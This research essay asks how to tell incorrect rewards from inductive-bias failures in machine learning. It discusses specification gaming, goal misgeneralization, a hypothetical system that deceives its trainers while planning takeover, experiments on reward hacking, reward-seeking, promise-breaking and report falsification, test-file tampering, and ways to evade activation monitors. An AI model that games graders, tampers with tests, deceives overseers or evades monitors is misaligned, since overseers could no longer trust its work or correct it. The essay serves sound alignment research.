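# Incorrect rewards or inductive biases: finding the cause of a machine-learning failure

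## Two ways that training can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and having its behaviour scored. The designers write the scoring rule, and a training procedure adjusts the program until high scores become common, without anyone specifying the right action for each situation. The method has produced game-playing programs, controllers for robot arms and part of the behaviour of today's chatbots.

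Systems that learn this way sometimes do things nobody wanted. One explanation is that the designers unintentionally gave high scores to bad behaviour, and the system learned it. Another is that the scores were right, but the system learned the wrong lesson from them and applied it in a new situation. It is often surprisingly hard to tell which happened, but engineers need to know because wrong scores need correcting, whereas a wrong lesson calls for more varied training situations or a different learning procedure.

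### How scores become a policy

Training changes the policy, which is how the system chooses an action or output in each situation. In present-day systems, the policy is a neural network, a very long formula whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The score is called the reward. In a game, it is a function R(s, a, s′) that takes a situation, an action and the situation that follows, and returns a number. For chatbots, the number often comes from human raters or from a second network that imitates them.

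Training repeats three steps. The policy, which is nearly random at first, acts for a while. The reward function scores what happened. The learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to better scores slightly more probable and actions that led to worse scores slightly less probable. The situations that come up during training, and how often each comes up, form the training distribution. How the policy behaves in situations that did not come up depends on how it generalizes.

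Rewards change the policy only inside this loop. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training has finished, the system's actions depend only on its parameters and no longer on the training objective. Somebody could still compute a reward for the system's new behaviour, but that would not change the policy.

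A toy example from the same paper shows that the rewards given in training do not fully determine what a system learns. A system learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different reward function, which gives 1 for reaching anything red, would return the same rewards for the same behaviour in these mazes, so training with either function would produce the same updates. If the trained system is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might go to a door or to a red object. More training on the original mazes would not help, because reaching a door and reaching something red are always rewarded identically there.

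Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can produce policies that both score well on the training data but act differently on new data. Whether training arrives at θ₁ or θ₂ depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the learning procedure's tendency to settle on some policies that fit the feedback over others.

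The tie between the two goals does not have to be exact. In one of their experiments, an agent in a small grid world gained points for apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. The training data did contain the information that separates the two goals, since apples had earned points and shields never had, but a policy that put too much weight on shields still scored well enough in training.

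### The boat and the coin

Researchers usually explain the two kinds of failure with two video games. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the older case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and trained an agent to maximize it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

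*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is named for this sort of behaviour, which meets the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. The paper attributes the boat's circling to badly designed intermediate rewards. Designers often add points for steps toward a goal, because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. In CoastRunners, those points changed which policy scored best.

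The other game is CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a program generates new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, while still handling enemies and obstacles as well as before.

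To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The coin still mattered slightly, since the agent missed it less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible would have.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, at least in the ordinary sense. The agent earned reward only for getting the coin, so it scored zero when it ran to the end of the level without it. This is the clearest difference from the boat game, where behaviour nobody wanted earned a high score.

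CoastRunners and CoinRun are now old examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models that increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. Nobody can read the reward for such models off a few lines of game code. People still agree, though, on how to classify the two games. Rohin Shah's *Pop quiz* (2023) argues against sorting failures this way in general, but it accepts CoastRunners as a clear instance of specification gaming and CoinRun as a clear instance of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unwanted goal after correct feedback.

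### Four outcomes and two names

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022) uses the contrast to distinguish four possible outcomes of training a policy until it earns high reward, then placing it in a different environment without further training.

| Behaviour in the new environment | Score under the original reward | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | any | Capability generalization failure |
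| Competent and desirable | any | Aligned behaviour |
| Competent and undesirable | high | Outer misalignment, or reward misspecification |
| Competent and undesirable | low | Inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization |

A single trained agent can produce three of these outcomes. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent did well when the expert was present. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered past every obstacle and followed that bot, while its reward fell further below zero. The boat is an example of the remaining outcome,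 since its "new" environment was the game it had trained on.

This scheme depends on what "competent" means. A commenter on Ngo's post, adamShimi, pointed out that it cannot mean "high reward", since inner misalignment comes with low reward, or "desirable". Langosco and colleagues formalize the idea by comparing two probabilities for a path τ that the system takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability averaged over agents with various possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over "devices", which are policies that map situations to actions without optimizing for anything. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

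The test works in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when the policy headed for the goal's former location, and about 0.07 when the policy got stuck after its starting point changed. But the calculation needs a prior over possible goals, and the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, while in other settings people judge competence informally by watching how the policy behaves.

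The names "outer" and "inner" are older than Ngo's scheme and first had a narrower meaning. Hubinger and colleagues were considering the possibility that a trained network might itself search through possible plans and pick those that do well on some objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on. It is called "outer" because it concerns the relation between the machine and the people outside it. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective inside the network, which lies entirely within the machine-learning system. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described the same distinction more plainly, as one between the loss function (the score that training minimizes, a reward with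 the sign reversed) and the objective that the model learns to follow internally.

Describing what the CoinRun agent did does not require assuming an internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate one. The meanings of "inner" and "outer" therefore drifted. A 2020 post, *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued that if any policy can score well in training and badly after release, the training set-up was a poor stand-in for the real task, so the failure is outer. Ngo replied that no training environment ever matches the real one, so this definition makes practically every failure outer. In the same discussion, one of the 2019 paper's authors granted that its definitions covered only optimizers, and that people, himself included, had been using the terms more broadly.

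The disagreement over terms depends on whether the training environment counts as part of the objective. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of environment in the task specification. On that reading, the fixed position of the coin was a specification error, and the textbook case of inner misalignment is a case of misspecification instead.

### Far from training

Ngo's table has a weakness even if everyone agrees on what its terms mean. Telling an outer failure from an inner one requires working out what the original reward would be for behaviour in the new environment. In CoinRun this is trivial, because the game's code returns 10 for the coin wherever it lies. It is nearly as easy for a program that learned Go against computers and now plays people, because a win counts the same against either opponent. When the new environment differs more from the training environment, there may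 be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, and they can assign different rewards to the same behaviour.

*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* (Chris Leong, 2024) describes a system trained to answer questions, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for incorrect ones. The system kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. Under the scoring rule as written, every easy question adds to the total, so the reward is high and the failure is outer. But the designers only applied the rule to ordinary conversations, and they would have penalised a kidnapping severely if they had seen one. If the reward includes that penalty, it is low and the failure is inner. Both versions of the reward agree with every score the designers actually gave, and the system's behaviour is the same in either case.

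Human judges do not remove the difficulty, since one then has to decide what they would have said, and under what conditions. *Pop quiz* mainly objects that the category depends on which hypothetical one picks. Hubinger ran into the same problem in the discussion under his *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), where he conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that "outer alignment" starts to break down as a concept where it is not. This matters because the failures that most concern Ngo are those of policies that stay competent in environments very different from their training environments, where the table works worst.

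It also seems odd to use the table to explain a failure at all. A reader of Shah's essay commented that the reward we would have given in the new situation, whether or not we know what it is, had no causal influence on the system, so it cannot be why the system misbehaved.

Ngo therefore offers a replacement based on the cause of a failure, which he writes is what people care about when a policy misbehaves. The policy gets no further training in the new environment, so its behaviour there depends on the rewards it received earlier and on how it generalizes from them. He calls a failure outer if it was mainly caused by incorrect training rewards (what makes a reward incorrect is disputed), and inner if it was mainly caused by inductive biases. He expects mostly outer failures when the new environment resembles the training one, and mostly inner failures when it is very different.

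This is a better question because it concerns things that happened, but the word "primarily" makes it hard to answer. Ngo himself calls the division rough, since both factors contribute to every action a policy takes. He suggests sharpening the question to how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour.

Rewards and the learning procedure both always affect the result, because the procedure takes scored behaviour as input and produces the finished parameters. The procedure needs rewards to push the policy in any direction, and without them the policy stays more or less random. The rewards, in turn, can change the policy only through the procedure.

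Even in these two clean examples, both the reward and inductive bias contributed to the failure. The points in the lagoon made circling score well, but Krakovna and colleagues note that a poorer learning algorithm may never find an intricate solution that a very good one finds, and people who play CoastRunners for the same points mostly try to finish the race. In CoinRun, inductive bias favoured "go right" over "go to the coin", but the agent learned to run right because the ten points were on the right in every training level.

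## What makes feedback incorrect

Blaming a failure on incorrect rewards requires identifying which rewards were incorrect. This is easy in the boat and coin examples, because the scoring rule is a few lines of code and what the designers wanted is obvious. It is much harder when people assign the rewards and the system may be planning something they cannot see.

Rohin Shah illustrated the difficulty with a quiz about an imaginary AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). A programmer describes in conversation what a change should do, and the system writes it. Human programmers check whether the result is useful. If it is, they merge it and the system gets a reward. During training, they judge correctly every time. After release, the system builds farms in which people have to spend all day merging pull requests that add nothing but useless print statements.

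In the quiz's longer version of the same story, the training is the same and the programmers' judgements are again all correct, but the system has noticed that it is in training. It writes useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah showed both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the long version inner misalignment. Those answers conflict, because the long version only adds information. If the added information makes the failure clearly inner, someone who has seen only the short version should answer "inner" or "can't tell".

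Shah has several guesses about what happened. People may answer "outer" when a story focuses on the training process and "inner" when it describes what happens inside the trained system, although most failures involve both. They may use "inner" to mean deception. Or they may have thought the scheming was unlikely when they heard the short version, and rounded a high probability of "outer" up to certainty. One reader of the quiz had reasoned roughly like that. Shah doubts that many others did, because he expects most researchers would find the long version fairly likely once they had heard the short one.

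The poll was small and informal, and the researchers quickly changed their minds when they discussed it further, so it is evidence about first reactions. These don't seem to follow any consistent rule. Consistent rules exist, but they differ on which feedback is correct.

### Three standards

One rule compares the reward with what the designers want in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training. Shah calls this an objective-based categorization. It distinguishes the objective the designers want, the one they build the system with, and the one that best describes the system's behavior. The failure is outer if the first two differ, and inner if they match but the system does something else.

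Whether the farms are an inner or an outer failure depends on how we state the objective that the designers built in. If it is "how well the pull request implements the feature, as a human programmer evaluates it", the print statements do badly, so the failure is inner. If it is "the probability that a human programmer merges the pull request", the farms do very well, so the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training, just as two readings of the scoring rule fitted the system that kidnapped people to ask it easy questions. The long version doesn't help, because we can't tell from the system's secret plans which description is right.

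A commenter on the quiz thought that the scoring function is the physical process of people reacting to the system's output and clicking the merge button. That process was a bad thing to optimize, so on this view both versions are mainly reward problems. Someone else could reply that the designers meant the way people evaluate code under normal circumstances and merely failed to sample any abnormal ones, and neither story includes anything that shows which view is right.

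A narrower rule applies only to the feedback people gave on the system's outputs during training. That feedback is incorrect if it rewarded a bad output or failed to reward a good one. Shah calls this approach generalization-based, because any failure the feedback doesn't explain counts as poor generalization. Under this rule, both versions of the story are cases of inner misalignment, since the programmers never merged a bad pull request.

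With this rule, designers know whether to repair the feedback or work on how the system generalizes. Applying it still requires some hypothetical rewards, because training favours whichever available action scores best. If the system could have avoided a security hole by leaving out a requested feature, but the programmers would have rejected that version, their approval of the insecure one looks worse than it did on its own. Real feedback also contains some mistakes, and the rule has no threshold for how many make a failure count as outer. Shah raised this problem himself in the discussion.

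Applying the rule also requires deciding when training ends. A commenter described a superintelligent system that gets good feedback, never leaves its training environment and causes a catastrophe there. Shah proposed treating everything before the moment the system starts to carry out its plan as training. That makes the rule applicable, but "generalization" then fits badly, since the situation after that moment may be identical to one before it.

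Under the strictest rule, feedback should reward a good output only when the system chose it for good reasons. By this rule, the long version is an outer failure because the programmers rewarded pull requests that the system wrote to deceive them. The short version is ambiguous because it doesn't include the system's reasons.

| Standard for correct feedback | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
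| Right score in every possible situation | Outer or inner, depending on how one states the objective | The same |
| Right score for the outputs in training | Inner | Inner |
| Right score, and only for outputs chosen for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Most common answer in Shah's poll | Outer | Inner |

None of the standards clearly leads to both of the researchers' answers. Under the right-reasons standard, the long version even counts as outer, though almost everybody had called it inner.

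Under that standard, programmers who review code could do their job perfectly and still give incorrect feedback, because they cannot see why the system wrote the code. Shah mentions a possible compromise for formally defined tasks, which would make correctness depend on what a checker with limited computing time could find out. Feedback would be correct if it caught every issue that someone could credibly demonstrate to that checker.

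### Rewards that nobody gave

Shah objected to the every-situation standard because nobody knows what reward the designers would have given in situations that did not occur. A commenter replied that people often do know, because they can run the reward function on the new situation, query the network that imitates human raters, or ask the raters themselves. The commenter objected to the standard because a reward nobody gave had no causal influence on the system, and Shah accepted this as another good reason to be sceptical.

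Suppose two laboratories train the same network on the same data with the same random numbers. One laboratory's reward function has an extra line that would give a million points for human farms, but no farm appears in training, so the line never runs. The two trained systems are identical, and both build human farms. Under the every-situation standard, one failure would still count as outer and the other as inner, even though deleting the extra line and retraining would produce the same system.

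I think this rules out using unseen rewards to explain a failure, though they can still help predict what happens next. If the laboratories continued training after the farms appeared, the line would start to run, and one system would learn to build more farms while the other would learn to stop building them.

John Wentworth reached a very different conclusion in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. He claimed that if optimization succeeds, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer alignment failure. His examples come from evolution, which he treats as a training process that selects for reproduction. A virus that spreads well among the rodents of one island may spread badly on the mainland. The virus has no goal, so an inner objective can't have caused the failure. It happened because reproductive success on the island was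 a poor proxy for reproductive success elsewhere.

He classifies birth control the same way. Wanting it did not reduce reproduction in the ancestral environment, where it wasn't available, and it does now. Masturbation, on the other hand, was available all along and presumably wasted a little reproductive effort, which evolution did not get round to eliminating. Wentworth therefore counts it as a true inner failure. (A commenter with no medical training suggested that it might have had health benefits, which would spoil the example but not the argument.)

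The general argument fits in a few lines. Let π* be a policy with the highest expected reward on the training distribution:

π* = argmax_π E_train[R(π)]

Suppose training produces a policy π that behaves badly after release. If π is one of the best-scoring policies, the training set-up gave a top score to a bad policy, and the failure is outer. Otherwise, the training procedure failed to find a higher-scoring policy, and optimization was imperfect.

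The scheming system in the long version of the pull-request story falls under the first case. It wrote perfect pull requests throughout training, and a training set-up that gives the maximum reward to such a system is misaligned. Inner failures remain possible only where the search is imperfect. Wentworth compares them to gene variants that bias inheritance in their own favour and so persist even though they somewhat reduce their carriers' reproductive success.

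The argument is valid, but it depends on a very strict test, which a training set-up passes only if every top-scoring policy also behaves well after release. One commenter replied that such objectives are pretty much impossible to find and proposed asking instead whether at least one top-scoring policy is good. A reward for reaching red things fails this easier test if the exits are sometimes blue, since the best policy for that reward would ignore a blue exit. A reward for reaching exits passes, even if all the exits in training are red and the system learns to go to red things. The first failure would be outer and the second inner, so designers would know to change the objective in the first case and the mazes in the second.

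Wentworth's two cases also leave out what determines which policy training produces when several tie for the best score, which matters for finding the cause of a failure. Even when optimization succeeds, the result depends on inductive bias and chance. One can accept that the set-up was at fault for allowing the tie and still want to know why training produced a bad policy instead of a good one.

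Hubinger replied that outer alignment should concern only the objective, not the training environment. He defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. A deceptive system has to misbehave on some input. Unlimited data would include that input, so the system would lose reward and would not be optimal. Hubinger therefore always classes deception as an inner failure, whereas Wentworth classes it as an outer failure whenever optimization is perfect.

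Other participants objected that even unlimited data from the training environment may not resemble the world after release. Hubinger explained that he meant all the data from both, but then the proportion of data from each matters. One participant gave the example of a system that predicts cancer from scans. A scan does not contain enough information to be certain, so with enough data the same image will appear for patients with and without cancer, and the best guess depends on which is more common. If that frequency changes after release, a system that was optimal on the pooled data can be wrong. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger was willing to stipulate that the environment is the one the system will actually encounter.

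With that stipulation the definition is consistent, but it again depends on rewards that nobody gave. Restricting the definition to the training distribution also causes a problem. Another commenter described a reward function that gives 100 points for walking into lava but is used only on training levels without lava. The reward function is fine on those levels, and a policy that later walks into lava does exactly what the function rewards, so the reward function and the policy would both count as aligned.

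Wentworth later added a note to his post, saying he had concluded that Hubinger and Ngo meant "outer alignment" in a way that ignores generalization errors. He restated his claim to say that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together give alignment. He thought their definitions were reasonable but still found the names misleading. I think the restated version is better because it treats the match between training and deployment as a separate item. Designers can change the training situations without changing the scoring rule or the learning algorithm, so investigators should record such a change separately, whatever they call the failure.

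### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

Nobody has built the pull-request system, but researchers have trained a real model only on good outputs and got worse behaviour as a result. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, set out to produce reward hacking without rewarding any hacks. (The names are the ones they use on the forum LessWrong.)

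The model had to solve simple programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the task is to return the smallest of three integers, but a test lists 20 as the correct output for the input 10, 20, 0. To pass, the model had to write code that recognises this input and returns the wrong answer. The researchers counted this special-casing as a hack.

The researchers began by generating answers under a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The prompt instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. The model hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, then used a language model to select honest ones and filter out any remaining hacks. One researcher also read many of the answers and removed two or three special-cased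 solutions that the language model had missed. The dataset was small, with 146 examples.

They then trained the model on these honest answers but deleted the instruction to hack, so that it learned to give such answers to an ordinary request. They call this re-contextualization. For comparison, they also trained with the instruction left in. The experiment used no numerical reward, but the model learned to imitate whatever passed the filter, so the filter determined which behaviour became more probable, as a reward would.

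On new problems from the same source, the re-contextualized model, which was trained with the instruction deleted, hacked significantly more than the baseline. The model trained with the instruction left in place hacked less than it had before training. When other OpenAI models were trained on the same honest answers, re-contextualization raised the hack rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which both hacked a lot to begin with. For every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

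The researchers also report that re-contextualized training on honest answers caused nearly as much hacking as standard training on answers that were all hacks. A reader found this comparison misleading because the standard training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to hack when told to. The reader argued that anyone trying to train a reward hacker would have deleted the instruction. When the researchers deleted it, training on hacks produced the most hacking.

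ariana_azarbal and colleagues attribute the effect to the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Half of the reasoning texts in the training set mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent identified a test as incorrect. In the problem about the smallest integer, the model considered adding a condition to work around the faulty expectation, then decided to write the correct function first and stopped there. Most texts were less striking. In a random sample of ten, one of the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

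Commenters proposed other explanations. The labels might have been imperfect, since a language model did most of the sorting. I doubt that missed hacks account for much, given only 146 examples and a good deal of reading by hand. The filter might also have selected for problems that are hard to hack, where a model can do little more than talk about a hack. The commenter who suggested this predicted that picking one honest answer out of several for each problem would at least halve the effect on other models. The researchers had already sampled ten answers per problem, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out for problems that the model nearly always hacked.

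Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even though the text doesn't seem to express that trait. This tends not to carry over between different models, so the researchers also tested models other than GPT-4o-mini, which had written the training text. The gap between the two kinds of training appeared in every model, so subliminal learning cannot explain all of it. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

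Training on the code alone, with the reasoning deleted, would test whether the reasoning caused the increase in hacking. Several commenters suggested this, and one expected most of the increase to vanish. The researchers agreed that the test would be very informative but had not run it, so the reasoning remains the most plausible explanation but is unproven. The mixed results across models are at least consistent with it, since GPT-4o-mini could learn to think about hacking from these texts, whereas a model that already hacked often had more to learn from seeing the honest answer at the end.

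TurnTrout described the result as a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that training makes a text more probable in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve strengthening the computation that first produced the text. The experiment shows that imitating suspicious reasoning leads to more hacking, but it is weaker evidence that training reinforced the original thought process.

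The feedback was correct by the training-output standard, since the filter let through only honest solutions. It was also correct by the every-situation standard, at least if we extend the feedback to the test problems in the natural way. Those problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the same judge would have rejected any special-cased solution to them. The feedback was incorrect only by the right-reasons standard, because the filter approved some answers whose reasoning aimed at passing the tests.

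I think the right-reasons standard is useful here because it suggests a specific repair, filtering the reasoning as well as the code. Someone who concluded only that the labels were perfect would have had no reason to try this. One of the researchers predicted that halving the share of texts that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in the other models.

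The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and they confirmed it only in this coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it. But one clear case is enough for the dispute about correctness, because it shows that two copies of a model can train on the same correct outputs and learn different habits, depending on the prompt the developers attach.

### Beliefs about the grader

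The right-reasons standard is usable only if someone can find out the model's reasons. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide because it can omit considerations that affect the model's behaviour. A more direct approach is to change the model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, set out to measure reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as an automatic checker in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that follows the developers' wishes. Their behaviour differs when the model believes that the grader rewards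 something the developers don't want.

To create such beliefs, the researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, written as if a certain claim were true. One set claimed that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops, while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what graders and users like, but the researchers avoided including examples of AI models acting on those preferences, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

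Let G be the grader, D the other party, f a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its opposite. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they produce f:

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with the other party, and zero for one that ignores both.

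The documents need to cover two parties because a model can extend a belief about one party to another. In early experiments, the researchers instilled only one preference at a time. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and used documents to teach it that EU law requires comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Judged by its behaviour alone, it would have seemed devoted to EU law. The model can't draw that conclusion if the documents give the two parties opposing preferences.

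To compare features, the paper converts each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. This corrects for the limited room that high rates have to rise. A model that already uses double quotes 95 percent of the time can gain at most five percentage points, however strongly it responds to the grader.

The researchers applied the method to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They measured three aspects of coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little or not at all, so it is unlikely that later snapshots had just become more responsive to documents in general.

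The next experiments tested honesty rather than style. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without that tool. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when the documents described the reverse. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

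The 87 percent rate was close to the late snapshot's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents about task completion hardly changed its behaviour, while those saying that the grader rewards honesty did. Both sets of documents greatly lowered the early snapshot's rate. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient regardless of what they said about the grader, which is one reason to trust the difference between the two copies more than either rate alone.

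To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack only weakly.

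These checks make me fairly confident that the gap measures what the researchers say it does, at least on coding tasks. It does not show why a model cares about the grader. The model could value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification, like the system in the long version of the pull-request story. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model might skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker might behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

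The instilled beliefs may also be weak. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall them in some test environments, and they cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. *Shallow Beliefs*, a later paper (2026), describes training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, followed by reinforcement learning on coding problems that a model could cheat on. It reports that the documents did not protect against the broader misalignment that can come with reward hacking, so a model can apparently learn a claim without the claim affecting all the behaviour it should.

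The grader gap is of limited use for judging feedback, mainly because it measures a snapshot's general tendency on a set of tasks. A rater following the right-reasons standard would need to know which particular outputs in training the model produced to please the grader, and the gap can't show that. The rising gap in o3 also doesn't show that OpenAI's rewards were wrong about any output. Flawed graders would encourage a model to attend to the grader, but perfect ones could too, since anticipating the grader scores well nearly everywhere.

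### Tampering with the reward

In reward tampering, the system changes the process that computes its score, which the discussion so far has assumed it cannot do. Many coding environments make tampering easy because the tests are files on the same computer the model works on.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a testbed for this possibility. The model's task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression and save it in one file. A separate test file checks the result. A model that cannot find the expression, or doesn't look for it, can still pass by rewriting the test file or overriding the checking function.

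In cases of tampering, it is unclear what "the reward" is. If it is the number that the computer returns after the change, tampering earns the maximum reward, and the failure looks like the boat's. If it is the check that the designers wrote, tampering earns nothing, and the failure looks more like the coin's. The training-output standard works well here if the tampering happens during training. The altered score is the one that updates the policy, and it rewards a bad output, so the feedback was incorrect. But the first attempt at tampering comes before any reward for it, so something else must explain that attempt.

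Sometimes the cause of a failure is earlier incorrect feedback on other tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* describes earlier work in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game, after which some models edited their own reward function. The rewards for the earlier tasks were incorrect, and the models generalized from those tasks to editing the reward function. In some of the paper's own experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini engaged in specification gaming after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within a single prompt. Their parameters did not change, so any effect of the scores in that prompt did not come from training the policy.

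Incorrect feedback can also fail to produce the expected harm. In one experiment with *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models trained with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly" added to the prompt. They exploited the loophole nearly 100 percent of the time during training, but almost entirely stopped without that sentence in the prompt. The habit depended on the prompt even though training had rewarded tampering throughout. Nearly the opposite happened in the perfect-labels experiment, where deleting an instruction before training spread a habit that the feedback had never rewarded.

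### Rewards based on activations

Training could also score a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers can sometimes tell what information these numbers represent. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. A monitor on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

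If the programmers in Shah's story had a detector like this for deceptive plans and withheld the reward whenever it fired, they could satisfy the right-reasons standard. Checking a system's thinking for deception is traditionally inner alignment work, but here it would become part of giving good feedback, which is outer alignment work. One commenter on the quiz concluded that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once the reward can depend on the system's thoughts. Shah replied that the terms can keep a meaning if good feedback is feedback that encourages doing the right thing for the right reasons.

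Shah's definition works, but it puts the boundary between incorrect feedback and bad generalization in a different place. If the programmers have no deception detector and the system deceives them, most people would say that their feedback was fine and the system generalized badly. If they have a detector and it misses the same deception, it is natural to say that they rewarded something they should have penalised. The system could have the same parameters and build the same farms in both cases.

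Using a detector in training also gives the system something new to exploit. The system could avoid the penalty by giving up its deceptive plans or by representing them in a form the detector doesn't recognise, and the detector would score both the same. Participants in the perfect-labels discussion saw the same problem with using a monitor of written reasoning as the reward. One of them called this practice "the forbidden technique".

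## What inductive bias covers

When the feedback does not explain a trained system's behavior, people tend to blame inductive bias. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025).

Mitchell argued that a learner needs inductive bias because examples alone never determine which rule to adopt. Without bias, it could repeat its examples but predict nothing new. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that every learning method a computer can run, including deep neural networks, has restrictive biases. Having a bias is therefore not a defect. The CoinRun agent needed one to get past obstacles in levels it had never seen, even though bias also led it to run past the coin.

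### Choosing among policies that fit

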